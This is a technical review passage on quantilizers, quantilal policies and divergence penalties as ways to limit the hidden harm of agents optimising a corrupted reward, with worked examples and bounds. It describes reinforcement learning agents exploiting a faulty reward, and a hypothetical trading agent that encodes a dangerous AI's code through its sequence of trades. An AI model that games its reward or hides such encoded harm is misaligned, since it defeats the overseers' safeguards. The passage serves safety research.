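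The imitator and the quantilizers used behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the action that a person took in each recorded state. The imitator learned from all the recordings and each quantilizer only from its top fraction. The networks had two layers of 20 units for Mountain Car and Hopper, and were larger for pinball, where the input is the screen image. Carey gives values of q between 0.125 and 0.5 in his description of the method, but lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01 in the caption to his results. The caption is probably right, because he discusses a result at q = 0.01. He trained with five random seeds.

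For comparison, Carey trained a reinforcement learning agent on the observed reward in each game, using SARSA for Mountain Car, PPO for the robot and Rainbow for pinball. All three agents got a high observed reward and a low true reward. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Carey chose SARSA because it performs well in Mountain Car when given the true reward, so its failure is due to the altered reward and not to weak learning.

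The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in all three games, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat plain imitation. Hopper quantilizers with larger q hardly improved on the imitator, and the quantilizers in Mountain Car and pinball did somewhat worse than it. Carey's abstract reports that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks, which is true of the optimisers but not of the imitator.

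Hopper suits the method because forward lean goes with good hopping in the human recordings, even though maximising lean makes the robot fall. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, derives a general condition for when such imitation helps. If a clone copies only the recordings that pass some test, its choices in a given state are, to a first approximation, better than the demonstrators' when the actions that make passing more likely also tend to be truly better. In Mountain Car, actions that make passing more likely can be worse, because a player who lingers on the right-hand slope collects observed reward while losing true reward at every step.

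Of the three games, Taylor's guarantee applies only to pinball, because any hidden error there is a penalty. The guarantee limits hidden penalties but doesn't ensure that a quantilizer earns more reward than an imitator. Observed reward rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper, but showed no clear trend in pinball. The pinball clones apparently didn't reproduce what made the best games score well, so the result provides little evidence about whether the score was safe to select on.

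The Hopper clones also differ from the theoretical quantilizer. For each joint, Carey's networks predict the probabilities of three movements (−1, 0 and 1), but the robot carries out their probability-weighted average instead of drawing one at random. If people push a joint forward half the time and backward the other half, the robot holds it still, even though nobody did that. The limit on the probability ratio doesn't cover such an action.

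### A few recordings, imperfectly copied

If an agent could replay recordings exactly, the ratio limit would still hold on average with only a sample of human behaviour. Suppose the agent picked one recording at random from the top qN of N, so that each of those had a probability of 1/(qN). A trajectory with base probability B(τ) appears on average N × B(τ) times among the N recordings, so the agent picks it with a probability of at most B(τ)/q, averaged over possible sets of recordings. The limit may not hold for a particular set. If one of the four best pinball games relied on the bumper trick, the agent would use the trick a quarter of the time.

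A clone has to generalise from the recordings, so its performance drops more when there are few of them. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022) analyse this kind of cloning in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* and point out that it uses only qN of the N recordings. The part of their error bound that comes from limited data is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number used, so reducing q from 1 to 0.01 makes this part about three times as large.

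Matching the best policy can require an extremely small q. If a task involves 20 choices and people get each one right half the time, only about one recording in a million shows all 20 made correctly. A network trained on all the recordings could still learn from the partial successes that a quantilizer discards.

Even mild selection can fail to help. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (2022) compared cloning all of a robot's trajectories with cloning only the best ones on four tasks. On the hardest task, picking up an object and placing it, the clone scored 0.818 with all the data, 0.789 with the top 90% or 70%, and 0.723 with the top half. On the other three tasks, dropping the worst 10% also lowered the score slightly. The differences are small compared with the spread of the scores, but selection did not improve the score in any of the six comparisons.

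Copying errors also accumulate within an episode. If each step earns a reward of at most 1, Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound the return lost to imperfect copying by

C × H² × √(2L),

where H is the number of steps and L is the average prediction error on the selected recordings. C is the largest factor by which a perfect copy would visit any state more often than those recordings did. H appears squared because there are H chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can spoil up to H steps. A clone that makes a serious mistake on one step in a thousand has only a 37% chance of getting through a thousand steps without one.

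The squared factor doesn't always apply. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) cites recent theory identifying settings in which the guarantee doesn't depend on episode length. Russo's own bound for environments without randomness also has no separate factor for length. Under that bound, the clone's success rate differs from that of a perfect copy by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the extra prediction error added up over an episode, so the bound stays small in long episodes only if the total error does.

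More data may not remove the problem. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) describes a clone trained on 80,000 time steps of human play in a tabletop ball game where each player controls a peg. The clone learned to follow the ball, but its peg ended up along the walls, where people don't put it. After a collision pushed the peg somewhere unfamiliar, the clone had no recorded example of how to recover. In a separate test with synthetic data, increasing the data from 80,000 to 5 million time steps made the clone a better imitator but did not measurably improve its results.

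This kind of drift lowers performance and can also undermine a quantilizer's safety guarantee. A trajectory along the wall may have a base probability of zero, and Taylor's bound doesn't limit the hidden cost of such a trajectory. The clone might do something harmful there that neither the demonstrators nor the reward encouraged.

### Luck that looks like skill

Even with unlimited recordings and perfect copying, a high return may be due to luck. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates this with three options that the recorded players choose equally often. One always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles with negative average rewards, and one of them gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Among the recordings with a reward of 1, two-thirds show the safe option and one-third show this gamble. A policy trained to imitate these recordings averages 2/3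 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2.5), or about −0.17, while always choosing the safe option would give 1.

Luck probably had little effect on Carey's results. Paster and colleagues note that simulated locomotion tasks and Atari games, the families that Hopper and Video Pinball belong to, are close to deterministic. In a random environment, a smaller q can make the problem worse. Russo gives an example with 100 slot machines whose payoffs are between 0 and 1. One machine averages 0.9 and nearly always pays close to that. The other 99 average 0.5, but mostly pay close to 0 or close to 1. The demonstrator uses them all equally often, and the clone copies only the pulls that paid more than some threshold.

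With a threshold of 0.8, which keeps about the top 30% of pulls, the good machine passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one about 30%. The good machine's share of the copied pulls rises from 1% to about 3%. With a threshold of 0.99, which keeps about the top 6%, the good machine passes only 1.5% of the time and a volatile one about 6%. The good machine's share falls to about 0.2%, and the clone does worse than the demonstrator. Every payoff in this example is real, so no reward is corrupt.

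Taylor avoids this problem by ranking actions by their expected observed value. Ranking recordings by the return they happened to get agrees with her rule only if chance plays little part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues bound how far chance can push the clone's return below the selection threshold. Suppose all episodes start in the same state and last 100 steps, and the clone copies the top tenth. If even one step in a thousand turns out differently from expected, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 120. The highest possible return is 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

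In a single-step choice, luck doesn't affect the limit on hidden cost, because an action that makes up a share B(a) of all recordings can make up at most B(a)/q of the selected ones, regardless of why they were selected. But over several steps, chance events can push the hidden cost above the limit.

Suppose people deliver parcels in a building where the lift is out of order one day in ten. Every parcel arrives on time when the lift works, but when it doesn't, only one person in a hundred delivers on time, by forcing a fire door. Of all the recordings, 90.1% show a delivery on time, so copying only those means q = 0.901, and no trajectory should become more than about 1.1 times as likely. But every successful recording from a day without the lift shows someone forcing the door, so the clone forces it on all such days. That is 10% of all days, compared with 0.1% for people, so the harm becomes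 100 times as common instead of at most about 1.1 times.

The selected recordings come almost entirely from days when the lift worked, and the clone can't control whether it works. Russo writes that a learner can imitate the actions but "cannot re-create the luck". He also proves that a perfect copy of the successful recordings never has a lower success rate than the demonstrators. Here the success rate rises from 90.1% to 100%, so someone who checked only whether deliveries were on time would see nothing wrong.

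### Attempts to remove the luck

Much of the research on luck concerns return-conditioned imitation, a close relative of Carey's method. The best-known example is the Decision Transformer. Return-conditioned imitation keeps all the recordings and trains a network to predict a person's next action from the current state and the return over the rest of the recording. When the agent runs, its designers enter a high return, and the network predicts what a person on course for that return would do.

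Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, sorts recordings into groups such that knowing the group doesn't help to predict how the environment will respond to an action. It then replaces each recording's return with its group's average. In the gambling example, every recording of the losing gamble gets −2.5, whether the player won or lost. On a scale where the best possible policy scores 1, ESPER scored 1.0 in that example, 0.99 in Connect Four and 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048. The Decision Transformer scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) objects that the groups can still contain information about chance events that the agent can't reproduce.

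The problem remains in more recent work. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), asking for a high return in a random environment selects actions with high best-case returns rather than high average returns. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high return in a game may only mean that the opponent played badly. An earlier remedy labels each situation with its worst-case return, but that label is accurate only if the game itself involves no chance.

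In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) address a different weakness. Standard return-conditioned imitation can't do better than the best recorded trajectory, even if one recording has a good beginning and another a good ending. At every step, their method looks up the best return that any recording achieved from the current state and conditions its action on that return. They prove that it does at least as well as the standard method, and it did better in their experiments.

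Combining the highest-scoring choices from different demonstrations is an improvement when the goal is to maximise an accurate reward. But it removes a quantilizer's protection, because the combined trajectory may be one people would almost never produce. If one person in ten makes the top-scoring choice at each of ten steps, independently, only one recording in ten billion would contain all ten choices. An agent that makes all ten every time could have ten billion times the hidden cost of the demonstrations.

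## Limits on state visits compared with limits on trajectories

Designers who want to keep an agent close to human behaviour can limit its state visits or its trajectories. A state cap limits how much more often the agent may visit any state than a trusted policy does, while a trajectory cap limits how much likelier it may be than that policy to follow any complete sequence of states and actions. An agent that makes the top-scoring choice ten times in a row may make each choice only ten times as often as people do, yet follow a sequence that people almost never follow. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018), by the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, shows how to find the best policy under a state cap.

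### A game against an adversary

The designers begin with a base policy β, such as a model of what a person would do in each situation. The agent picks a policy π. An adversary who knows π then picks a penalty w(s) for every state. No penalty may be negative, and their average under the base policy may be at most 1:

Σ d_β(s) w(s) ≤ 1.

Here d_β(s) is the share of discounted time that the base policy spends in state s. The agent's score is its average observed reward minus η times its average penalty:

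Σ d_π(s) (R̂(s) − η w(s)).

The designers choose the number η. If the hidden cost of state s is η w(s), then η, like K in Taylor's theorem, is the highest average hidden cost that the designers think the base policy could have. The agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case score, which Kosoy calls the quantilal policy.

The worst case works as it did for Taylor's quantilizer. If t is the largest ratio of d_π(s) to d_β(s) in any state, the average penalty is at most t, and the adversary can reach t by putting the whole penalty on a state with that ratio. An agent that visits states the base policy never visits has no guarantee. For any other policy, the worst-case score is

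Σ d_π(s) R̂(s) − η t.

This is Taylor's guarantee with t in place of 1/q. Taylor's agent can give any action any probability, but an agent in an MDP has to move from one state to the next, so it can't always spend its time in exactly the top fraction of the base policy's states.

Instead of choosing η, the designers can fix a cap of 1/q and maximise observed reward among the policies with d_π(s) ≤ d_β(s)/q in every state. The two versions are nearly equivalent. Carey's post *when to use quantilization* explains that varying the cap gives the best available trade-offs between observed reward and guaranteed cost. Choosing η selects one of these trade-offs.

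### Why the best policy may be random

In the flat from the first section, the robot starts in the hall and discounts at γ = 0.9, so the first step has a tenth of the total weight. The observed reward is 0.1 in the hall, 0.8 in the kitchen and 1 in the bathroom, where the reading is faulty. Suppose the base policy copies a person who stays in the hall for the whole run 50% of the time, goes straight to the kitchen and stays there 45% of the time, and goes straight to the bathroom and stays there 5% of the time. Then d_β is 0.55 for the hall, 0.405 for the kitchen and 0.045 for the bathroom. The bathroom's reward is too high by 1, so the average hidden cost is 0.045, and the designers set η to 0.045.

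| Policy | Observed reward | Largest ratio | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the person | 0.424 | 1 | 0.379 |
| Always go to the kitchen | 0.730 | 2.22 | 0.630 |
| Kitchen 90%, bathroom 10% | 0.748 | 2 | 0.658 |
| Always go to the bathroom | 0.910 | 20 | 0.010 |

The best policy is to leave the hall at once and pick the kitchen with probability 0.9 and the bathroom with probability 0.1. No policy with one fixed action per room scores above 0.630. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy with one fixed action per room, but here the adversary can exploit such a policy. A robot that always goes to the kitchen spends 2.22 times as much time there as the person does, and would lose 0.1 if the hidden cost were in the kitchen. Moving a tenth of its visits to the bathroom brings the ratio to 2 in both rooms.

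If someone who knew that the bathroom was the corrupt room chose the robot's policy, they would send it to the kitchen, where it would earn a true reward of 0.73. The robot earns 0.072 less than this because its policy is chosen without that knowledge. The value of η need not be exact, since the same policy is best for any η between 0.009 and 0.324. Above that range the robot should copy the person, and below it the robot always goes to the bathroom.

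If the robot could start in any room, the answer would be an ordinary quantilizer that draws from the top 45% of the person's state visits. It would choose between the two rooms with the same probabilities, and its guarantee would be 0.72. The guarantee in the table is lower because the robot has to spend its first step in the hall.

A base policy also avoids two weaknesses of drawing states or policies uniformly. If the bathroom were divided into 20 tiles, a uniform draw over states would count it 20 times, but under d_β the tiles would share its 0.045. The number of routes to the bathroom, which was a problem when drawing uniformly among high-reward policies, doesn't matter either, because d_β depends on how often people go there.

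### Why the agent needs no memory

The person in the example decides once whether to stay in the hall and then keeps to that decision. A robot without memory can produce the same state-visit distribution (0.55, 0.405 and 0.045) by leaving the hall with probability 1/11 at every step and choosing the kitchen nine times out of ten when it leaves.

The same replacement works for any policy. Let φ(s, a) be the share of discounted time in which a policy is in state s and takes action a. Visits to a state come either from starting there or from arriving from another state (or staying put), so for every state s′

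Σ_a φ(s′, a) = (1 − γ) × (probability of starting in s′) + γ Σ φ(s, a) T(s′ | s, a),

where the sum on the right covers all states and actions. Now take a policy that does use memory, compute its φ, and define a new policy that takes action a in state s with probability

φ(s, a) / Σ_b φ(s, b).

The new policy looks only at the current state. The old policy's state-visit distribution satisfies the equations for the new policy, and for a fixed policy with γ below 1 these equations have only one solution. So the new policy visits each state as often as the old one. The worst-case score depends only on how often each state is visited, so memory can't improve it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) develops a softer penalty on drift from a trusted policy, and it also starts from the fact that a policy's return depends only on how often it visits each state and takes each action.

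### Finding the policy with linear programming

Searching through policies one by one would be hopeless, but the shares φ(s, a) make the problem linear. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities under constraints that are also weighted sums, and standard algorithms solve it in a time that grows only polynomially with its size. In Kosoy's program, the unknowns are all the shares φ(s, a) and the worst-case score v. The program maximises v under these constraints:

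- Every φ(s, a) is at least 0, and together they add up to 1.
- The shares satisfy the equation above for every state.
- φ(s, a) is 0 in any state that the base policy never visits.
- For every state s that the base policy does visit, v is at most the average observed reward minus η × Σ_a φ(s, a) / d_β(s).

The last line replaces infinitely many possible penalties with one constraint per state. This is enough because every allowed penalty is a weighted average of penalties that each fall on a single state (and possibly of no penalty), so one of the single-state penalties is always among the worst. The agent's policy follows from the shares the program finds, using the formula in the previous subsection. The policy can take any action in states the agent never reaches.

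On the grid of 25 tiles with five actions, the linear program has 126 unknowns, while there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies that assign one fixed action to each tile. Kosoy initially proved that an algorithm can approximate the best policy to any given precision in polynomial time. The linear program finds the best policy exactly if all the inputs are rational numbers.

The technique is older, and researchers use it for constrained MDPs, in which an agent must keep certain average costs below set limits. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) expresses the value of a policy and its constraints as linear functions of the visit shares. *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that any set of shares satisfying the flow equations can be achieved by some randomised policy, and that these sets form a convex space, so any mixture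 of two achievable sets is also achievable. The designers specify the costs in those problems, whereas Kosoy's adversary chooses them, so the designers only have to limit their average under the base policy.

The program requires the transition probabilities, which an agent still learning about its environment doesn't have. It also requires d_β, which the designers might estimate from recordings. A state missing from the recordings would then get an estimate of 0, and the program would forbid the agent to visit it. A state that appears once by chance may get an estimate many times too high, which weakens the cap where there is the least data.

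### A trajectory cap implies a state cap

Suppose an agent keeps to a trajectory cap of 1/q, so that it makes no trajectory more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does. Let P(τ) and B(τ) be the probabilities of trajectory τ under the agent and the base policy, and let n(s, τ) be the share of time that τ spends in state s. An agent's state visits are an average over its trajectories, so

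d_π(s) = Σ P(τ) n(s, τ) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(τ) n(s, τ) = d_β(s)/q.

The agent therefore also keeps to a state cap of 1/q. This holds with or without discounting.

The converse is false, as an example with two choices shows. An agent chooses A or B, then X or Y. A and X each earn a reward of 1, and B and Y earn nothing. The states are the start, A, B, X and Y, where X and Y are the same states whether the agent came through A or B. The base policy makes each choice independently, with probability 1/2 for each option, so each of the four trajectories has a probability of 1/4.

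Always choosing A and then X doubles the visits to A and to X, but it quadruples the probability of the trajectory AX, from 1/4 to 1. A state cap of 2 therefore allows this policy, but a trajectory cap of 2 does not. The table shows the best policy under each cap.

| Trajectory | Reward | Base policy | State cap of 2 | Trajectory cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, X | 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A, Y | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
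| B, X | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B, Y | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Average reward | | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

The trajectory cap limits the probability of AX to 1/2, and the rest has to go to AY and BX, which each have a reward of 1. It makes no difference how the agent divides the rest between them.

The extra reward under the state cap comes with a risk. Suppose A is cleaning the bath with bleach and X is treating it with an acidic descaler. Each product is safe by itself, but the acid releases chlorine gas if bleach is still in the bath. The gas is released in a quarter of runs under the base policy and in every run under the state-capped policy, so the harm is four times as common under a cap of 2.

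Most people would know not to combine the two. Suppose they bleach the bath on half of all days and descale it on the other half, never both. The base policy then visits A half the time and X half the time, as before, but AX has a probability of 0. A state cap of 2 still allows the agent to choose A and then X every time. People stay safe by never doing both on the same day, and the frequency of visits to each state doesn't show this. A trajectory cap of any size forbids AX because any multiple of 0 is 0.

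A cap on pairs of states and actions would catch this harm, because the agent reaches for the descaler while still in state A. It would miss the same harm if the agent had to fetch a brush before reaching for the descaler, in a state that didn't record what was already in the bath.

### Which harms a state cap covers

A state cap is sufficient when the hidden cost of a trajectory is the sum of fixed costs h(s) for the states along it. The expected hidden cost then depends only on how often the policy visits each state, so a state cap of 1/q limits it to 1/q times the base policy's expected hidden cost, as in Taylor's theorem.

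A trajectory cap gives the same limit for any hidden cost that is never negative, even if the cost does not add up across state visits. It therefore covers more kinds of harm than a state cap, but it can reduce observed reward. Every policy that meets the trajectory cap also meets the state cap, so the best state-capped policy gets at least as much observed reward as the best trajectory-capped one. Designers who are confident that harm is additive could therefore lose reward by using a trajectory cap, without getting a better limit on harm.

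Losses are additive by construction in the corrupt reward MDP of Everitt and colleagues. A corrupt state has a fixed true reward and a fixed observed reward, so each visit to the shower adds the same loss, whatever the robot did before. A state cap limits the loss from such errors just as well as a trajectory cap does, as long as the errors never make a state look worse than it is. Wasted electricity and wear on the floor are roughly additive too.

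Damage that happens only once is not additive. Suppose that under the base policy, a robot strays onto a white carpet in one run out of 100, stays for 100 steps, and stains the carpet with its first step. The base policy then spends an average of one step per run on the carpet. An agent that takes a one-step shortcut across the carpet on every run has the same average. Its ratio for the carpet is 1, which meets even the strictest state cap, but it stains the carpet 100 times as often as the base policy.

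Kosoy's game discounts penalties at the same rate as rewards, so at γ = 0.9 a visit to a corrupt state after 50 steps counts for about half a percent of a visit at the start. If late harm is just as bad as early harm, a cap on discounted visits lets the agent postpone harmful visits instead of avoiding them. Designers can reduce this problem by raising γ toward 1.

### Ten choices in a row

The difference between a cap on state visits and a cap on trajectories grows quickly with the length of the task. Suppose the base policy makes ten independent choices, each with an equal chance of taking an option that earns 1 or an option that earns 0. It then has 1,024 equally likely trajectories. An agent that always takes the option that earns 1 visits ten states twice as often as the base policy does, but it makes one trajectory 1,024 times as likely. A harm that requires all ten of those choices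 can therefore become 1,024 times as common, even though the agent stays within a state cap of 2.

The reward lost under a trajectory cap also grows with the number of choices. With 10 choices, the base policy averages 5, and a state cap of 2 allows the full 10. Under a trajectory cap of 2, the agent draws from the best 512 trajectories, which average 6.23. With 1,000 choices, the base policy averages 500 and the state-capped agent earns 1,000, but a trajectory cap of 2 allows only about 513, and a trajectory cap of 1,000 allows about 553. When choices are independent, nearly all trajectories have close to the average number of good options, so even the top thousandth are not much better than the rest.

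A fixed trajectory cap therefore keeps the agent close to plain imitation on a long task. A state cap doesn't become stricter as the task gets longer, so it is more practical for an agent that runs for months. Designers who use a state cap have to make sure that the states record whatever could turn harmless steps into a harmful sequence.

### Quantilizing each step separately

The simplest way to use a quantilizer in a long task is to quantilize every action. Each action is then at most 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, but a trajectory of n steps can be up to (1/q)ⁿ times as likely. With q = 0.5, a ten-step trajectory can be up to 1,024 times as likely.

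To keep the trajectory ratio below 10 over ten steps, q must be at least 0.794 at each step, so the agent can discard only about the worst fifth of its options. Over 1,000 steps, q must be at least 0.9977, so the agent can discard only about a quarter of a percent of its options at each step, which leaves hardly any room to improve on the base policy.

Quantilizing each step doesn't ensure a state cap either. In the example with ten choices, the state ratio stays at 2 because no state records the earlier choices. Suppose instead that each of the ten choices is between two doors, and the wrong door leads out of the building. A person choosing at random reaches the last room once in 1,024 attempts on average. An agent that always picks the right door reaches it on every attempt, so the ratio for that room is 1,024. A state cap of 2 would let the agent reach that room only about twice in 1,024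 attempts.

Per-step quantilization can also lose reward. To rank its options at one step, the agent has to assume how later actions will be chosen. If it assumes that the base policy will choose them, it misjudges its options, because it will keep choosing for itself. Suppose a robot can either sweep by hand, for a reward of 0.6, or fetch a machine that earns 1 on the right setting and 0 on the wrong one. People choose the right setting half the time, so fetching the machine is worth 0.5 if a person sets it and 1 if the quantilizer does. A robot that expects human choices will therefore sweep by hand.

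*Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* (2025) examines this mismatch in agents that condition each action on eventual success. Such an agent picks actions that would lead to success if the original distribution made all later choices, even though the agent will make those choices itself. More accurate prediction doesn't fix this, because the predictions still assume that the original distribution makes the later choices. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once, as in Kosoy's linear program, doesn't have the problem.

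### Taylor's repeated games

MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Taylor had compared two ways of playing a pair of independent games. In each game the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount, and the base distribution is uniform. With q = 0.125, the agent can quantilize each game separately, drawing both numbers from the range 0.875 to 1. It can instead quantilize the pair, drawing uniformly from all pairs that add up to at least 1.5, which make up an eighth of all pairs.

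| Method | Average total | Highest ratio for a pair | Highest ratio for one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Quantilize the pair | 1.67 | 8 | 4 |
| Quantilize each game | 1.875 | 64 | 8 |

If only pairs with both numbers above 0.875 have any hidden cost, quantilizing each game separately multiplies the base distribution's cost by 64, while quantilizing the pair multiplies it by at most 8.

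Taylor then also assumes that the cost of a pair is the sum of the costs of its two numbers, with the same cost function in both games. Separate quantilization now has at most 8 times the base cost, because each term grows by at most that factor. The joint draw is then unnecessarily cautious, because it gives up about 0.2 of the total to prevent a harm that the designers have ruled out.

To show how badly the assumption can fail, Taylor describes a program that buys or sells one share every minute, with each action equally likely under the base distribution. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. By choosing when to sell, the trading program could write the code of a dangerous AI. Each choice would be only twice as likely as under the base distribution, so an additive analysis would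 put the expected harm at no more than twice that of random trading. But the whole sequence would be 2 to the power of a million times as likely as under the base distribution.

Taylor doesn't expect separate quantilization to produce such a sequence, because the agent would pick each trade for its value in that minute and would have no reason to encode anything in the sequence. The danger is greater for an agent that plans its trades together and checks only that no single trade becomes too likely. Taylor leaves open whether some assumption weaker than additivity would permit something like separate quantilization while still ruling out the hidden program.

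### Adding history to the state

Many of the harms that a state cap misses occur when the state leaves out part of what the agent has already done to the world. If the trading program's state described its environment completely, it would include the file on the other computer, and a state cap would limit how often the agent produces any particular file. Similarly, a bathroom full of chlorine gas is physically different from one that only contains descaler, so a complete description would include that difference.

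If every state records the full history so far, the two caps are equivalent. Each possible final state belongs to exactly one trajectory, so the ratio for the final state equals the ratio for the trajectory. A cap of 1/q on these enlarged states therefore implies a cap of 1/q on trajectories, and the earlier proof shows the converse. The state cap also no longer allows more reward than the trajectory cap. In the example with two choices, the final states become AX, AY, BX and BY, and a cap of 2 on them allows an average reward of 1.5.

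Recording the full history in each state greatly increases the number of states. A task with ten 50–50 choices needs 21 states if each state records only the latest choice, and 2,047 if each records all the choices so far. With 30 choices, full histories require over two billion states. The linear program can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states, but with full histories that number grows exponentially with the length of the task.

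Designers can add to the state just the parts of history that seem likely to matter. For the carpet, the state only has to distinguish the robot's first step onto it from later ones. The base policy takes that first step in one run out of 100, so an agent that crosses the carpet on every run visits the first-step state 100 times as often, which a state cap of 2 forbids. For the bath, the state must record which product the robot used last.

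If designers don't know which events interact, they might let each state include the last few choices. With ten fifty-fifty choices and states that record the latest two, a cap of 2 limits the chance of two good options in a row to 1/2. The agent can then average 7.5 good options, between the 10 allowed by the plain state cap and the 6.23 allowed by the trajectory cap. One such policy takes the good option with probability 3/4 on the first choice. After a good option it takes another with probability 2/3, and after a bad one it always takes a good one. This protects against harms that come from two neighbouring choices, but not directly against the carefully timed trades, because any two of them in a row look ordinary.

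### Choosing policies in a random environment

So far, the agent's choices alone have determined the trajectory. In a stochastic environment, chance also affects it, so the agent cannot draw a trajectory from the top fraction and be sure of carrying it out. It can only choose a policy, which produces a probability distribution over trajectories.

A trajectory cap still makes sense for such an agent. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probabilities of the action and the resulting transition. The starting and transition probabilities are the same for the agent and the base policy, so they cancel when the trajectory's probability under the agent is divided by its probability under the base policy. This leaves the product, over all steps, of the agent's probability for the action divided by the base policy's. The agent satisfies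 the cap if this product is at most 1/q for every trajectory that can occur.

For example, in the building with the unreliable lift, quantilizing the recordings of parcel deliveries with q = 0.901 keeps only the on-time deliveries. Among these, the lift is out of order on about one day in 900 instead of one in ten. No policy can make the lift break down less often, and the clone that copied those recordings forced the fire door whenever the lift was out of order.

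An agent that applies the same cap of 1/0.901, or about 1.11, to its own trajectories cannot control whether the lift works. When the lift is out of order, the agent can force the door with a probability of at most 1.11%, compared with 1% for people. It delivers on time on 90.11% of days, barely more often than people do, and the harm stays within the promised limit.

Such an agent may need a memory, unlike Kosoy's. Each time it makes an action more likely, it uses up part of the cap, and how much remains depends on its past actions. In the example with ten choices, an agent that draws from the best half of all trajectories has to count the good options it has taken, because the count affects how likely it should be to take the next one.

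The agent can also quantilize over whole policies, drawing one from the top fraction q of a base distribution ranked by expected observed reward. If no policy becomes more than 1/q times as likely, neither does any trajectory, because a trajectory's probability is an average over the policies that might produce it. The draw therefore satisfies both a trajectory cap and a state cap. The base distribution has to reflect how people behave, since a uniform one would bring back the problem of many routes to one corrupt state. In the building with the lift, 1% of the base distribution might be a policy of forcing the door whenever the lift is out of order, and 99% a policy of never forcing it. The door-forcing policy ranks first, with a 100% success rate, and a quantilizer with q = 0.901 picks it with probability 0.01/0.901. The agent then forces the door 1.11 times as often as people do, compared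 with 100 times for the clone.

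## Penalties on drift from a trusted policy

Kosoy's linear program needs a constraint for every state, which is impractical when the states are screen images or pages of text. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy, works from samples of the agent's behaviour instead. A sample can easily miss the one state with the highest probability ratio, but it often gives a usable estimate of an average. Designers therefore tend to replace the hard cap with a penalty on an average of the ratios, and train the agent to maximise

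average observed reward − λ × drift from the base policy,

where λ is a weight that they choose. The protection depends on which average they use, and on whether it covers the agent's actions or the states it visits.

### Two averages of the probability ratio

Let P be the agent's distribution over options and B the base distribution. The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence is the agent's average of the logarithm of the ratio:

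KL(P‖B) = Σ P(a) log(P(a)/B(a)).

The χ² (chi-squared) divergence is its average of the ratio itself, minus 1:

χ²(P‖B) = Σ P(a) (P(a)/B(a) − 1).

Both are 0 if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the agent ever does something that has probability 0 under the base distribution. With natural logarithms, KL is measured in nats.

The base distribution in the earlier example has 1% corrupt, 19% good and 80% ordinary actions. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 takes a corrupt action 5% of the time and a good one 95% of the time. Both are five times as likely as under the base distribution, so KL is log 5 = 1.61 and χ² is 5 − 1 = 4. A second agent takes a corrupt action 30% of the time and otherwise chooses among the good and ordinary actions as the base distribution does. Its probabilities are 30 times those of the base distribution for corrupt actions and 0.707 times for the others,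 so KL is 0.3 log 30 + 0.7 log 0.707 = 0.78 and χ² is 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 0.707 − 1 = 8.5.

| Agent | Chance of a corrupt action | KL | χ² | Maximum ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | 5% | 1.61 | 4 | 5 |
| Corrupt 30% of the time | 30% | 0.78 | 8.5 | 30 |

The second agent is closer to the base distribution in KL divergence, although it is six times as likely to take a corrupt action. The logarithm grows so slowly that a very high ratio adds little to the divergence if it applies to only part of the agent's behaviour.

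### What each limit guarantees

If no hidden cost is negative and the ratio of the policy's probabilities to the base distribution's never exceeds t, then by Taylor's theorem on quantilizers, the policy's expected hidden cost is at most t times K, the average hidden cost under the base distribution.

A limit on χ² also requires the variance V of the hidden cost under the base distribution. The agent's expected hidden cost exceeds K by Σ (P(a) − B(a)) h(a). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a sum of products by the sizes of the two lists multiplied, then gives

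expected hidden cost ≤ K + √(V × χ²).

This holds even if some hidden costs are negative.

For KL, a standard inequality says that for any number u above 0,

expected hidden cost ≤ (KL + log E)/u,

where E is the average of e^(u h(a)) under the base distribution. This is useful only if E is finite for some u, so the probability of a large cost has to fall at least exponentially as the cost grows. Statisticians call such a distribution light-tailed.

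The table shows how likely each limit allows a disaster to become if the agent gets the same budget as the quantilizer above.

| Chance under the base distribution | Maximum ratio of 5 | χ² of 4 | KL of 1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 21% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% | 2% | 23% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 0.2% | 15% |

If a disaster becomes 100 times rarer in the base distribution, the ratio cap makes it 100 times rarer for the agent too. The χ² limit makes it about ten times rarer, and the KL limit reduces its probability much less. So only the ratio cap controls the expected harm from disasters that are very rare and correspondingly severe.

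### The policy that a KL penalty favours

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, a paper on training language models, gives the best policy under a KL penalty, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation. The best policy multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with observed reward:

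P(a) is proportional to B(a) × e^(R̂(a)/λ).

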